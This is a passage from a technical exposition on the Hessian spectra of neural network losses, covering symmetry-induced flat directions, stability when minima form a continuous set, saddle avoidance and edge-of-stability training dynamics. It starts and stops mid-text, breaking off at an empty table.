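Away from critical points, the second term remains, and the loss may curve along the symmetry direction g = (θ₁, −θ₂). For example, the two-parameter network with target 1 has output 0.5 at θ = (1, 0.5). Its Hessian there is diagonal with entries 0.25 and 1, so no eigenvalue is zero, and the curvature along g is 0.4. At (2, 1), where the output is too large, the curvature along g is −0.8. The loss curves along g because the path of equal loss bends. A straight step along the path's tangent leaves the path by an amount proportional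 to the square of the step, which changes the loss where the gradient is not zero. All of this curvature comes from the residual term, because the output doesn't change to first order along g.

Some symmetries move the parameters in a straight line, and these give the Hessian a zero eigenvalue at every point. For example, adding the same vector to the final-layer weights of every class shifts all outputs equally, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Here g is constant, so G is zero and Hg = 0 everywhere. Arjevani uses this to show that if a cross-entropy classifier has a fully connected final layer and h units in its last hidden layer, the Hessian of its loss has at least h zero eigenvalues at any parameter setting.

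Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the outputs unchanged, but it produces no flat direction because the swap is discrete. No partial swap preserves the outputs, so there is no α to differentiate with respect to and no velocity g. The two parameter settings have the same loss and curvature, but the loss can vary in any way between them.

### Linear networks and the ε² law

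ReLU rescaling gives one flat direction per hidden unit, but the number of weights between two layers grows with the square of their width, so exact symmetries of this kind can account for only a small part of the bulk. A linear network, which multiplies matrices with no activation function between them, has many more flat directions from symmetry.

A two-layer linear network with w inputs, w hidden units and q outputs computes f(x) = W₂W₁x. Inserting any invertible matrix M and its inverse between the layers leaves the output unchanged, since W₂M⁻¹MW₁ = W₂W₁. Setting M = exp(αA) gives a continuous symmetry for every w-by-w matrix A, with velocity (AW₁, −W₂A). Diagonal matrices A rescale the hidden units, and others mix them. The w² independent choices of A generically give w² zero eigenvalues. Counting parameters gives the same number, since the network has w² + wq parameters but can represent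 only a q-by-w matrix, which has wq entries. These zeros do not depend on the amount of data, so they also appear in the expected loss.

In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) propose that the bulk of near-zero Hessian eigenvalues in a nonlinear network is a remnant of these symmetries. To test this, they used an activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε, so the network is linear at ε = 0 and a ReLU network at ε = 1. They generated targets with a randomly weighted teacher network and computed the Hessian of a student network with the same weights. The student therefore fits the targets perfectly, and its Hessian equals the Gauss–Newton matrix.

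With w = 20 and q = 3, the linear network has 460 parameters and 400 zero eigenvalues. As ε increases, 20 of these stay at zero, one for each hidden unit's rescaling. The other 380 rise, almost all in proportion to ε², even though the Hessian itself changes in proportion to ε. This is because the curvature along a symmetry direction v is the average of (∇f·v)². In the linear network, ∇f·v is zero. The nonlinearity makes it of order ε, so the curvature is of order ε².

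The eigenvectors also change little. Kühn and Rosenow measured the overlap of each ReLU eigenvector with the linear network's 400-dimensional symmetry subspace, meaning the share of the vector's squared length that lies inside it. The overlap was close to one for the bulk and close to zero for the 60 directions that the linear network predicts to be curved. Three further outliers arose because ReLU outputs are never negative, which gives the network's gradient a non-zero average. The agreement is weaker with a second hidden layer, where most eigenvalues depart from the ε² law before ε reaches 1 and the overlap of the leading eigenvectors levels off near 0.2.

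### The CIFAR-10 test

Kühn and Rosenow then trained a ReLU network on CIFAR-10, and it reached 53 per cent test accuracy. The network had 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units each, ten outputs and no biases, for a total of 410,880 parameters. Rescaling and the softmax shift together give it 384 exactly flat directions at a critical point, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the number of parameters.

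For the prediction, they copied the trained weights into a network without the ReLUs. They also rescaled the images so that the 100 input directions with the most variance had equal variance and the rest had much less. Softmax reduces the ten outputs to nine effective ones, so the linear network predicts 100 × 9 = 900 high-curvature directions and 409,980 flat or nearly flat ones. About 85 per cent of the flat ones arise because, in the linear network, the layers after the first hidden layer pass on only nine combinations of its 128 units. Changes to the first layer that affect only the other 119 combinations therefore have no effect on the output. In the ReLU network, such changes do have some effect because different images switch on different units.

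Among the 5,000 leading eigenvectors of the trained network's Hessian, the first 900 had almost no overlap with the predicted flat subspace, apart from nine outliers. Overlaps near one appeared only after the first 900. The low overlap of the first 900 is the informative result. The high overlap of the later eigenvectors is weak evidence by itself, because the subspace is so large that a random vector has an overlap of 0.998 with it.

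The 5,000 eigenvectors together spanned 95 per cent of the predicted 900-dimensional high-curvature subspace, whereas 5,000 random directions would span about 1.2 per cent. The remaining roughly 406,000 eigenvectors share the last 5 per cent, so on average they lie almost entirely in the predicted flat subspace. This locates the bulk eigenvectors without computing them, but does not predict the size of their eigenvalues.

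In a smaller experiment, Kühn and Rosenow used a one-dimensional convolutional network, which slides a set of 11 weights along its input. Such a network has 11 continuous symmetries if the input wraps around at the ends. They removed the wrap-around, which leaves one exact symmetry. The 11 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues still lay almost entirely in the original symmetry subspace. This overlap is informative because a random vector would have an overlap of only about 0.055.

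### Arjevani's symmetric reference

Arjevani also explains the spectrum as a disturbance of something more symmetric, but looks for symmetries of the Hessian instead of symmetries of the weights. The Hessian can have symmetries that the weights lack. For example, the sum of the products of all pairs of n variables has a Hessian with zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else. Reordering the variables leaves this matrix unchanged, which forces n − 1 of its eigenvalues to be equal. With n = 10, the eigenvalues are 9 (once) and −1 (nine times). They are the same even at a point with ten different coordinates, which reordering would move.

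In a neural network, such a symmetry can come from the network's derivatives and the data together. Exchanging two input coordinates may leave the data distribution unchanged, and exchanging the changes to the matching first-layer weights may cancel the effect of the first exchange on the output. If both hold, the Hessian of the expected loss has a symmetry that neither the network nor the data has alone. Arjevani therefore modifies the architecture or the data slightly to get a reference case with many such symmetries, derives the repeated eigenvalues of its Hessian, and tracks how they split on the return to the original.

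One example is a three-layer ReLU network with 18 parameters that separates two clouds of points, a task from the 2016 experiments of Sagun, Bottou and LeCun. If the two output biases must be equal, 17 parameters remain. At the solutions that training finds, the Hessian then has 11 zero eigenvalues, and the other six form three equal pairs. Letting the biases differ adds a zero eigenvalue and splits two of the pairs. The larger of these two pairs becomes the two outliers found in the 2016 experiments. With k clusters whose centres are perpendicular, one eigenvalue occurs k − 1 times. Random centres split it into k − 1 separate outliers, which explains why the number of outliers grows with the number of classes.

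In this account, the near-zero bulk has several sources, one of which arises when all second-layer weights and biases of a three-layer ReLU network are positive. Every second-layer unit is then always on and acts linearly, so changes to the second layer that cancel out in the third do not affect the output. With h inputs, h units in each hidden layer and one output, this gives h(h − 1) zero eigenvalues of the Hessian at almost every such point, regardless of the data or whether the point is critical. For h = 10, that is 90 of the 231 eigenvalues. Rescaling symmetries supply only 20 directions, and those are guaranteed to be flat only at critical points. When Arjevani replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, this large set of exact zeros disappeared.

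Arjevani argues that weight symmetries generally account for a vanishing share of the exact zero eigenvalues. This is compatible with Kühn and Rosenow's result, because most of the symmetries they use are only approximate in a ReLU network. In both accounts, flat directions also appear where the network behaves like a linear one. The whole network behaves approximately linearly in Kühn and Rosenow's account, while a single layer behaves exactly linearly in Arjevani's positive-weight example.

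Kühn and Rosenow use approximate symmetries to predict which directions are flat, and they checked the prediction in a network trained on real images, but they do not explain the finer groups of eigenvalues. Arjevani derives those groups, including the outliers, for networks of fixed, small size, but mainly for Gaussian data and solutions with an explicit formula. The treatment of larger architectures is so far mostly short sketches. The approximate symmetries have more direct evidence for predicting the bulk of the eigenvalue spectrum in an ordinary trained network.

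### Low-variance inputs

Data can also make directions flat without any symmetry between layers. For a linear model f = w·x trained on half the mean squared error, the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs. If the inputs have mean zero, a direction in which they have variance 0.0001 has curvature 0.0001. In a deeper network, changing the first-layer weights along such a direction has little effect on the output. If a pixel is black (value zero) in every training image, its first-layer weights have no effect on the training loss, so their directions are exactly flat at every parameter setting.

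The Hessian's eigenvalues can spread out without uneven data, a common explanation for the whole spectrum. *Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies deep linear networks on inputs with equal variance in every direction. It proves that, from a specially balanced starting point, the Hessian still develops a group of dominant eigenvalues, a group of smaller non-zero eigenvalues and a group of zeros. For example, suppose four 10-by-10 weight matrices learn a target of rank 5 whose non-zero singular values all equal 1. If the layers also start with equal non-zero singular values, the paper's formulas give 25 eigenvalues near 4, 50 near 1 and 325 near zero.

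The eigenvalues in the two non-zero groups differ by a factor equal to the number of layers, which is far too small to explain the range of eigenvalues in real networks. Uneven variances in the data probably account for much of the rest. When Kühn and Rosenow trained on CIFAR-10 images with their original variances, the eigenvalues spread out, there was no longer a sharp change after the 900th eigenvector, and coverage fell from 95 to 88 per cent.

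### Weight decay

Weight decay penalizes large parameters, often by adding (β/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. At any given θ, this adds β to every eigenvalue of the Hessian and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. It also moves the minimum, which changes the curvature of the original loss at the minimum.

Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, work this out for a product of two parameters. With target 1 and β between 0 and 1, the penalty replaces the hyperbola of solutions with two isolated minima, at θ₁ = θ₂ = ±√(1 − β). The direction that was flat now has curvature 2β. Half of this curvature comes from the penalty and half from the residual term, because the output is now 1 − β instead of 1.

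The penalty leaves some directions flat. In a linear network, rotating the hidden units into one another changes neither the output nor the length of the parameter vector, so these directions stay flat while the other reparametrizations gain curvature. Ersoy and colleagues note that the unpenalized loss must have curvature −β along these flat directions, because the penalty adds β and the total is zero. A Hessian computed without the penalty would therefore have slightly negative eigenvalues even at a true minimum of the penalized loss.

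In a ReLU classifier, weight decay removes both kinds of exact symmetry described above, rescaling and the softmax shift, because both change the length of the parameter vector. This can restore the first classical premise, but only weakly. The weight decay Kühn and Rosenow use adds 0.0002 to each eigenvalue, so these directions remain nearly flat.

### Exact and approximate flatness

In the 460-parameter network, the number of zero eigenvalues drops from 400 at ε = 0 to 20 at any ε > 0. But the eigenvalues themselves hardly change when ε is small. At ε = 0.01, those that follow the ε² law are one ten-thousandth of their size in the ReLU network. The conclusion of any argument based on the number of zero eigenvalues, or on whether minima are isolated, can therefore change abruptly when the network barely changes.

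Perturbation theory, which calculates how far eigenvalues and eigenvectors move when a matrix changes slightly, is the suitable tool for approximate flatness. Displacements along a direction with a small positive eigenvalue still shrink, however slowly, so the classical formulas remain valid.

When the Hessian has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, the loss may be constant along a symmetry, or it may have a single minimum, as x⁴ does. The eigenvalue is zero in both cases, so telling them apart requires the shape of the solution set or the higher-order terms of the loss.

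## Stability when minima form a continuous set

The classical stability theorem does not apply to a minimum with a zero eigenvalue, but such a minimum need not be unstable. It may be isolated and attract nearby runs very slowly, or it may belong to a continuous set of minima that training approaches quickly.

### Functions that share a Hessian

The functions x² + y⁴, x² − y⁴, x² + y³ and x², all taken as functions of x and y, have a critical point at the origin, where each Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. With a learning rate between 0 and 1, gradient descent shrinks x in the same way on all four, while y changes as it does in the one-variable examples y⁴, −y⁴, y³ and 0.

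| Loss | New value of y | Start at y = 0.1 | Start at y = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y⁴ | y − 4ηy³ | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |
| x² − y⁴ | y + 4ηy³ | moves away | moves away |
| x² + y³ | y − 3ηy² | approaches 0 | moves away |
| x² | y | stays at 0.1 | stays at −0.1 |

The origin is an isolated minimum of the first function and a saddle of the second. It is also a saddle of the third, but the loss there decreases only towards negative y. For x², the origin is one point on a line of minima.

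Higher derivatives decide between these cases, but they can be hard to use. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of sums of terms qᵢⱼxᵢ²xⱼ², whose Hessian at the origin is zero. Deciding whether the origin is a minimum of such a sum is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every choice of coefficients.

### Slow convergence without curvature

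A short calculation gives the speed of the slow convergence on a quartic. The loss x⁴/4 has gradient x³, so one step of gradient descent turns x into x(1 − ηx²). The multiplier gets closer to 1 as x gets closer to zero. When ηx² is small, 1/(1 − ηx²)² ≈ 1 + 2ηx², so each step adds about 2η to 1/x². After t steps from a starting point x₀,

x ≈ 1/√(1/x₀² + 2ηt),

which is close to 1/√(2ηt) when t is large. With η = 0.1 and a start at x = 1, the distance is about 0.07 after 1,000 steps and 0.007 after 100,000. Each further factor of ten takes a hundred times as many steps as the last. In a direction of curvature 1, every factor of ten takes about 22 steps.

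Lee and colleagues relate the convergence rate to how quickly the gradient shrinks near the minimum. Suppose ‖∇L‖ is at least some constant times (L − L\*)ᵃ, where L\* is the loss at the minimum. If a is at most ½, the distance shrinks exponentially. If a lies between ½ and 1, the guarantee weakens to a constant divided by t^((1 − a)/(2a − 1)). For x⁴/4, the gradient is proportional to L^¾, which gives 1/√t again. For x⁶, a is 5/6 and the rate is only 1/t^¼.

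Methods that use curvature slow down too. Near an ordinary minimum, Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, roughly doubles the number of correct digits at every step. On x⁴, it only reduces the distance to the minimum by a third at each step. Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, use this example to show how a singular Hessian can slow convergence. They also show that this slowdown can be avoided if the zero-curvature directions lead to other minima, as they do for f(x, y) = x².

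### The surface of solutions

In overparameterized networks, zero-curvature directions at a perfect fit usually lead to other perfect fits. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, considers networks whose outputs are smooth functions of D parameters, with D > qN, where N is the number of training examples. For generic data, the parameter settings that fit every example exactly, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension D − qN. "Generic" means that if this statement fails for the given targets, an arbitrarily small change to them can make it hold.

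Each of the qN equations usually removes one dimension from the set of solutions, just as one equation in three-dimensional space usually defines a surface and two define a curve. Exceptions arise when the equations are not independent at a solution, for example when two surfaces touch without crossing. By Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth maps, the targets for which the equations are dependent at some solution have zero volume among all possible targets. So for almost all targets, the network with 25 parameters and 16 training points has a nine-dimensional surface of solutions, if it has any.

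Cooper also shows that where the equations are independent, the Hessian has exactly qN positive eigenvalues and D − qN zeros. The earlier count gave only an upper limit on the number of positive eigenvalues. The curvature is therefore zero only in directions tangent to the surface and positive in all others.

The theorem does not guarantee that the surface exists, but Cooper constructs a perfect fit for networks that use a smooth variant of ReLU and have at least as many units in the last hidden layer as there are training examples. According to *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), perfect fits probably exist in much narrower networks. The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU networks, because they have kinks. It also does not cover classifiers trained with softmax and cross-entropy. As Chemnitz and Engel (2025) point out in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability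 of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly 1 at finite parameter values, so the loss never reaches zero and the solution set is empty. The results that follow therefore mainly concern networks that fit numerical targets.

### Stability as convergence to a nearby minimum

No point on a surface of minima can attract every training run that starts nearby, because some of those runs start at other minima on the surface, where the gradient is zero, and stay there. A run from a random start also generally has zero probability of ending at any one chosen minimum, because there are uncountably many.

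Chemnitz and colleagues therefore redefine stability. They call a minimum stable if, for every patch of the surface around it, however small, gradient descent converges to some minimum in that patch from a set of starting points with positive volume. With a Gaussian random start, training then has a positive probability of ending within any given distance of the chosen minimum.

Their matching definition for isolated fixed points requires only that the set of starting points that converge to the fixed point have positive volume. This is weaker than Lyapunov's definition. On x² + y³, for example, runs that start with small positive y converge to the origin, while runs that start with negative y leave, so the origin satisfies their definition but not Lyapunov's.

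### Why curvature across the surface is enough

Near a minimum on the surface, a small displacement splits into a part along the surface and a part across it. To first order, a step of gradient descent leaves the first part unchanged and multiplies the second by factors 1 − ηλ, where λ runs over the positive eigenvalues. Chemnitz and Engel prove that only these factors determine stability, with the familiar threshold of 2/η. The minimum is stable in the new sense if the largest λ is below 2/η and unstable if it is above.

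A multiplier of exactly 1 could in principle allow small nonlinear effects to add up into a long drift along the surface. The proof rules this out. Nothing moves on the surface itself, so near it the movement along the surface in one step is at most δ times the distance w from the surface, where δ is small close to the minimum. If every step also shrinks that distance to at most γ times its previous value, with γ < 1, the total drift is at most

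δw(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δw/(1 − γ).

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the run drifts by at most a tenth of its initial distance from the surface.

The theorem has three conditions. The gradients of the network's outputs on the training examples must be linearly independent at every solution, which makes the surface smooth. The random starting distribution must give zero probability to exactly those sets that have zero volume. Gradient descent must not compress a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume in a single step. The theorem does not cover solutions with a sharpness of exactly 2/η, although Chemnitz and Engel expect most of them to lie next to stable ones.

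All of this determines which part of the surface training can reach, but not where on that part a run will end. The linearized step has no preferred position along the surface, so the end point depends on the starting point and on the path the run takes before it gets close to the surface.

### The curve xy = 1

The two-parameter network of Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar illustrates each of these points. Its loss is L = ½(xy − 1)², and its minima form the two branches of the hyperbola xy = 1. At each minimum, the Hessian has eigenvalue x² + y² along (y, x), which points across the curve, and eigenvalue 0 along the tangent (x, −y).

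With η = 0.5, the stability condition is x² + y² < 4. Substituting y = 1/x gives x⁴ − 4x² + 1 < 0, or

2 − √3 < x² < 2 + √3.

Gradient descent can therefore settle where x is between about 0.52 and 1.93 on the positive branch, or between about −1.93 and −0.52 on the negative branch. The table shows three runs.

| Start | End | Sharpness at the end |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1.19, 0.84) | 2.12 |
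| (1.5, 0.5) | (1.54, 0.65) | 2.80 |
| (2.1, 0.5) | (1.74, 0.57) | 3.37 |

The first two runs end at different stable minima because they start in different places. The third starts very close to the minimum (2.1, 0.476), which has a sharpness of 4.64 and is unstable. The error xy − 1 changes sign at every step and grows in size from 0.05 to 0.55 over eleven steps. It then shrinks toward zero as the run converges to the stable stretch.

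As the learning rate rises, the stable stretches shrink. At η = 1 they reduce to the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the sharpness is 2, the lowest value on the curve. For any larger η, every minimum is unstable, and the set of starting points that converge to one has zero volume. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove that linear networks with squared loss in general have a learning rate above which every minimum is unstable. The non-zero eigenvalues grow without bound far out along the surface of minima, so the sharpness has a lowest value on that surface.

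### Well-behaved degeneracy

Rebjock and Boumal use the Morse–Bott property to describe degenerate minima of this kind. It requires the minima to form a smooth surface and the curvature to be zero only in directions along that surface. The curve xy = 1 and the line of minima of x² both have this property. The function x² + y⁴ does not, because its zero-curvature direction leads away from its only minimum.

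For losses with continuous second derivatives, they prove that the property is equivalent, near a minimum, to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

L(θ) − L\* ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖² / 2μ.

Here μ is a positive constant that can be arbitrarily close to the smallest positive eigenvalue if we stay close enough to the minimum. The inequality and the descent lemma together imply that each step removes at least a fraction 2μη(1 − ηK/2) of the excess loss L − L\*. With η = 1/K, the fraction is μ/K. The loss therefore still converges exponentially, and the condition number changes from infinity to K/μ.

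This relaxes the first classical premise, so a minimum need not be isolated as long as every zero eigenvalue corresponds to a direction along a smooth surface of minima. The guarantee may still be weak in practice, because measured spectra often contain many tiny positive eigenvalues. If μ/K is one in a million, the bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in excess loss only after more than two million steps.

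### Where sets of minima cross

Measuring curvature across the set of minima fails where branches of the set cross. The loss x²y² is zero on both axes, so its minima form a cross. Away from the origin, the set is locally a smooth line, and at a point (a, 0) the curvature is 2a² across the axis and zero along it. At the origin, both eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero, even though the loss rises along the diagonals. The set has no single tangent direction there, so curvature across it is undefined.

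Along a diagonal, the loss at distance s from the origin is s⁴/4, and a run that starts there approaches the crossing at the slow 1/√(2ηt) rate. With a small learning rate, runs that start near the origin but off the diagonals end on one of the axes, away from the origin, but they also slow down if their endpoint is close to the crossing. With η = 0.1, reducing the distance from the x-axis by a factor of ten takes about 10 steps near (1, 0) and about 1,150 near (0.1, 0). No positive μ satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality throughout a neighbourhood of the origin. Rebjock and Boumal prove that if a loss has continuous second derivatives and satisfies this inequality near a minimum, its minima form a smooth surface there. The inequality must therefore fail near every crossing of this kind.

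Cooper's theorem implies that the set of minima crosses itself only for exceptional targets. For example, the minima of the loss ½(xy − c)² form a cross when the target c is 0 and a smooth hyperbola for every other c. But a target close to an exceptional one still gives a nearly singular landscape. For c = 0.0001, the sharpness at the minimum (0.01, 0.01) is only 0.0002, so convergence there is very slow even though the minimum satisfies every condition of the stability theorem.

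Targets need not be generic, either. If a smaller network can already represent the target, the extra units of a larger one can contribute nothing in several ways. Suppose one tanh unit fits the target exactly and stays fixed, while a second adds a·tanh(wx) to the output. The second unit contributes nothing only if a = 0 or w = 0. These two lines of solutions cross at a = w = 0, and near the crossing the loss is roughly proportional to a²w².

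*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same kind of structure in wider two-layer networks. When a network with fewer hidden units fits the target, the global minima of the larger network form a connected union of flat subspaces. Because there are finitely many subspaces, they can be connected only if some of them intersect. Second derivatives alone cannot describe these intersections, which is one reason to use measures based on the volume of low-loss parameters.

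### What the saddle-avoidance theorems cover

Degeneracy also affects which saddles training can get stuck at. Lee and colleagues call a critical point a strict saddle if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. They prove that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle if the size of the curvature does not exceed K anywhere and the learning rate is below 1/K. This result holds even if the Hessian at the saddle also has zero eigenvalues.

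The proof starts near the saddle, where the direction of negative curvature has a multiplier above 1, so runs move away unless they start on a certain surface. This surface has at least one dimension fewer than the parameter space, so it has zero volume. For learning rates below 1/K, a gradient descent step never sends two points to the same place, and its inverse is smooth. The points that reach the surface after any given number of steps therefore also have zero volume, and so do all these points together. For example, ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y² has a strict saddle at the origin and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). With a small learning rate, only runs that start exactly on the line y = 0 converge to the saddle.

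This argument treats one saddle at a time. If the saddles are isolated, there are at most countably many, and a countable union of sets of zero volume has zero volume. A continuous set of saddles has uncountably many points, so this step fails. Panageas and Piliouras solved the problem in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) by covering the saddles with small neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood has a surface of zero volume that contains every run that stays inside the neighbourhood, and countably many neighbourhoods are enough to cover all the saddles. One of their examples, 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z, has a whole line of saddles with eigenvalues 2√2, 0 and −2√2. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun cited this extension in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) as a step towards theory that allows for the singular Hessians they had measured.

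The curvature bound remained a problem, since even ½(xy − 1)² has no global K. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, remove it by showing that, for any loss with continuous second derivatives, gradient descent avoids strict saddles at almost every fixed learning rate. They also show that some learning rates are exceptions. One of their losses equals ½(x² − y²) close to the origin and ½(x² + y²) at distances above 2. With η = 1, a single step takes every point beyond that distance to the saddle at the origin, but a slight change in the learning rate prevents this.

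None of these theorems bounds the escape time. Musat and Boumal cite earlier work in which gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to leave a strict saddle when it starts in some regions of positive volume.

The theorems do not cover saddles without a strictly negative eigenvalue. The multipliers at these saddles need not include one above 1, so the runs that converge to them need not start on a surface of zero volume. On x² + y³, every run that starts near the origin with positive y converges to it, and these starting points make up half of those nearby. On x² − y⁴, runs leave the origin unless they start with y = 0. The two functions have the same Hessian at the origin, so determining whether a saddle attracts a sizable share of nearby runs or almost none again requires higher derivatives.

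Non-strict saddles occur even in simple networks. The two-layer loss ½(xy − 1)² has a strict saddle at the origin, where its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Adding a third layer gives ½(xyz − 1)², whose second derivatives are all zero at the origin. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) reports that, with squared loss, two-layer linear networks have only strict saddles, while those with three or more layers can have non-strict ones. Non-strict saddles do not always trap training. In the three-layer example, x² − y² and y² − z² stay constant in the limit of infinitely small steps, so a run can reach the origin only if x, y and z start with equal magnitude, and such starting points have zero volume.

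## Training at the edge of stability

Gradient descent moves away from any minimum sharper than 2/η, but the threshold does not determine where it goes next. The unstable run on the curve xy = 1 settled at a flatter minimum, although the second classical premise assumes divergence. Large networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, also do not diverge when they become unstable, and many remain unstable for most of training.

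### Sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there

Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured its sharpness throughout. They first used squared error and a very small learning rate, 2/600, which set the threshold at 600. After a brief initial dip, the sharpness rose for the rest of the run, but it was still below 600 when the network reached 99 per cent training accuracy. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

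With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. When the sharpness reached 200, the parameters began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the quadratic approximation predicts. The oscillations were at first too small to affect the loss noticeably, but about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed 200, the loss spiked. It then resumed falling, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured something similar in 2020, based on experiments with random batches.

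The learning rate η determines where the sharpness levels off. In one run, Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, then cut η to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new threshold. They also tried momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. On a quadratic, the standard form of momentum raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, and the measured sharpness levelled off at that value. The plateau is unlikely to match the formula for both algorithms by coincidence.

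They found the same behaviour in eleven small architectures with two loss functions each, in a transformer trained on WikiText-2, in deep linear networks and in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. One of these classifiers, a VGG network with batch normalization, shows how much the classical limit can slow training. Under a close numerical approximation of gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

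Updating η during training does not improve the older advice to set it to 1/λmax. On the tanh network, recomputing 1/λmax at every step ensured that the loss always fell, but a constant rate, set to 1/λmax at the start of training, reached a low loss sooner. The updated rate shrank as the sharpness rose, and the smaller steps slowed training more than the occasional increases in loss did under the constant rate.

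The pattern has exceptions. Sharpness rises much less in shallow or very wide networks and on small or easy datasets, so a learning rate below the threshold can be reasonable there. With cross-entropy, sharpness usually drops near the end of training, because the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1 and the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ in the Gauss–Newton matrix shrinks. ReLU networks sometimes begin to oscillate when sharpness is slightly below 2/η, possibly because a small step can carry a unit across its kink, where the quadratic approximation is poor.

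### Switching to the quadratic approximation

The quadratic approximation could still be roughly right if the divergence it predicts is slow. Cohen and colleagues tested this directly. At six points in each of two training runs of the tanh network, they replaced the real loss with its quadratic approximation around the current parameters and continued gradient descent on the replacement.

| Loss function | Learning rate | Switches before the edge | Switches at the edge |
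|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2/60 | steps 200, 400, 600 | steps 800, 1,000, 1,200 |
| Squared error | 2/200 | steps 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 | steps 5,000, 6,000, 7,000 |

Before training reached the edge of stability, the loss on the quadratic approximation nearly matched the loss on the real landscape. At the edge, the loss on the quadratic quickly grew very large, while training on the real landscape continued to make progress. The experiment covers one small network, but it separates two parts of the second premise. The quadratic approximation correctly predicts when the oscillations begin but is wrong about what happens once they are large.

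A related effect can occur at the start of training. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues reported in 2020 that training can still converge when a network's initial sharpness exceeds 2/η. They found that the parameters sometimes become unstable and then land in a flatter region, and they called this a catapult. The unstable run on xy = 1 is a small version of it, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability may amount to an endless series of tiny catapults. That explanation is incomplete without a force that pushes training towards flatter regions.

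### The third-order term

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found this force in the first term that the quadratic approximation leaves out. Let S(θ) be the sharpness at a reference point θ and u the top eigenvector there, with length 1. If training has moved a distance x along u, the gradient is

∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The middle term produces the oscillation. The last term contains ∇S, the direction in which sharpness increases fastest. It appears because S is the curvature along u, and the loss's third derivatives measure how that curvature changes with position. A gradient step subtracts η times the right-hand side, so part of the step is −½ηx²∇S, which lowers the sharpness.

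The oscillation reverses at every step, so the middle term largely cancels over two steps. The last term depends on x², so it has the same sign on both sides and accumulates.

To follow the two effects together, let s = S − 2/η be the excess sharpness. The multiplier along u is 1 − ηS = −(1 + ηs), which gives

x → −(1 + ηs)x,

s → s + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α = −∇L·∇S is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is ‖∇S‖². While s is negative, oscillations die out and the sharpness climbs by about ηα per step. When s becomes positive, x starts to grow exponentially. Once |x| exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness falls until s is negative and the oscillations shrink again. Then the cycle repeats.

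Damian and colleagues call this feedback self-stabilization. They point out that a change of variables turns the smoothed equations into the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, in which the two populations rise and fall in turn without either growing forever. The oscillations are larger when progressive sharpening is faster and smaller when β is larger, meaning that sharpness changes more steeply.

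The argument assumes that α is positive, so it takes progressive sharpening as given. It also assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold. The short derivation, but not the full proof, further assumes that ∇L and ∇S both lie in directions where the Hessian is zero. In this simplified picture, training lowers the loss and adjusts the sharpness entirely by moving along flat directions.

### A flat direction along which sharpness changes

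Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives a two-parameter loss that shows all of this:

f(x, y) = ½(y + ζx)x² − ε(x + y).

When ζ = 0, the term ½yx² forms a valley along the y-axis, with walls that steepen as y increases. The small term −ε(x + y) tilts the landscape so that the loss decreases slowly towards larger y.

The second derivative is y in the x-direction and 0 in the y-direction, and the mixed derivative is x. On the valley floor, where x = 0, the Hessian therefore has eigenvalue y in the x-direction and 0 in the y-direction. The loss is flat along the y-direction, but the sharpness changes along it because the sharpness equals y. This change is a third derivative, so the Hessian at a single point does not capture it. Classical analysis therefore treats the y-direction as neutral, even though it is the direction that matters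 most for the stability of x.

With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, one step of gradient descent is

x → (1 − 0.3y)x + 0.003,

y → y + 0.003 − 0.15x².

A run that starts near the floor at y = 6 gains about 0.003 in y per step and reaches the threshold, 2/0.3 ≈ 6.67, after about 222 steps. Beyond it, the multiplier for x is below −1. At y = 6.8, for instance, it is −1.04, so each overshoot is 4 per cent larger than the last. The effect on y depends on how large x has become:

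| Size of x | Change in y per step |
|---|---|
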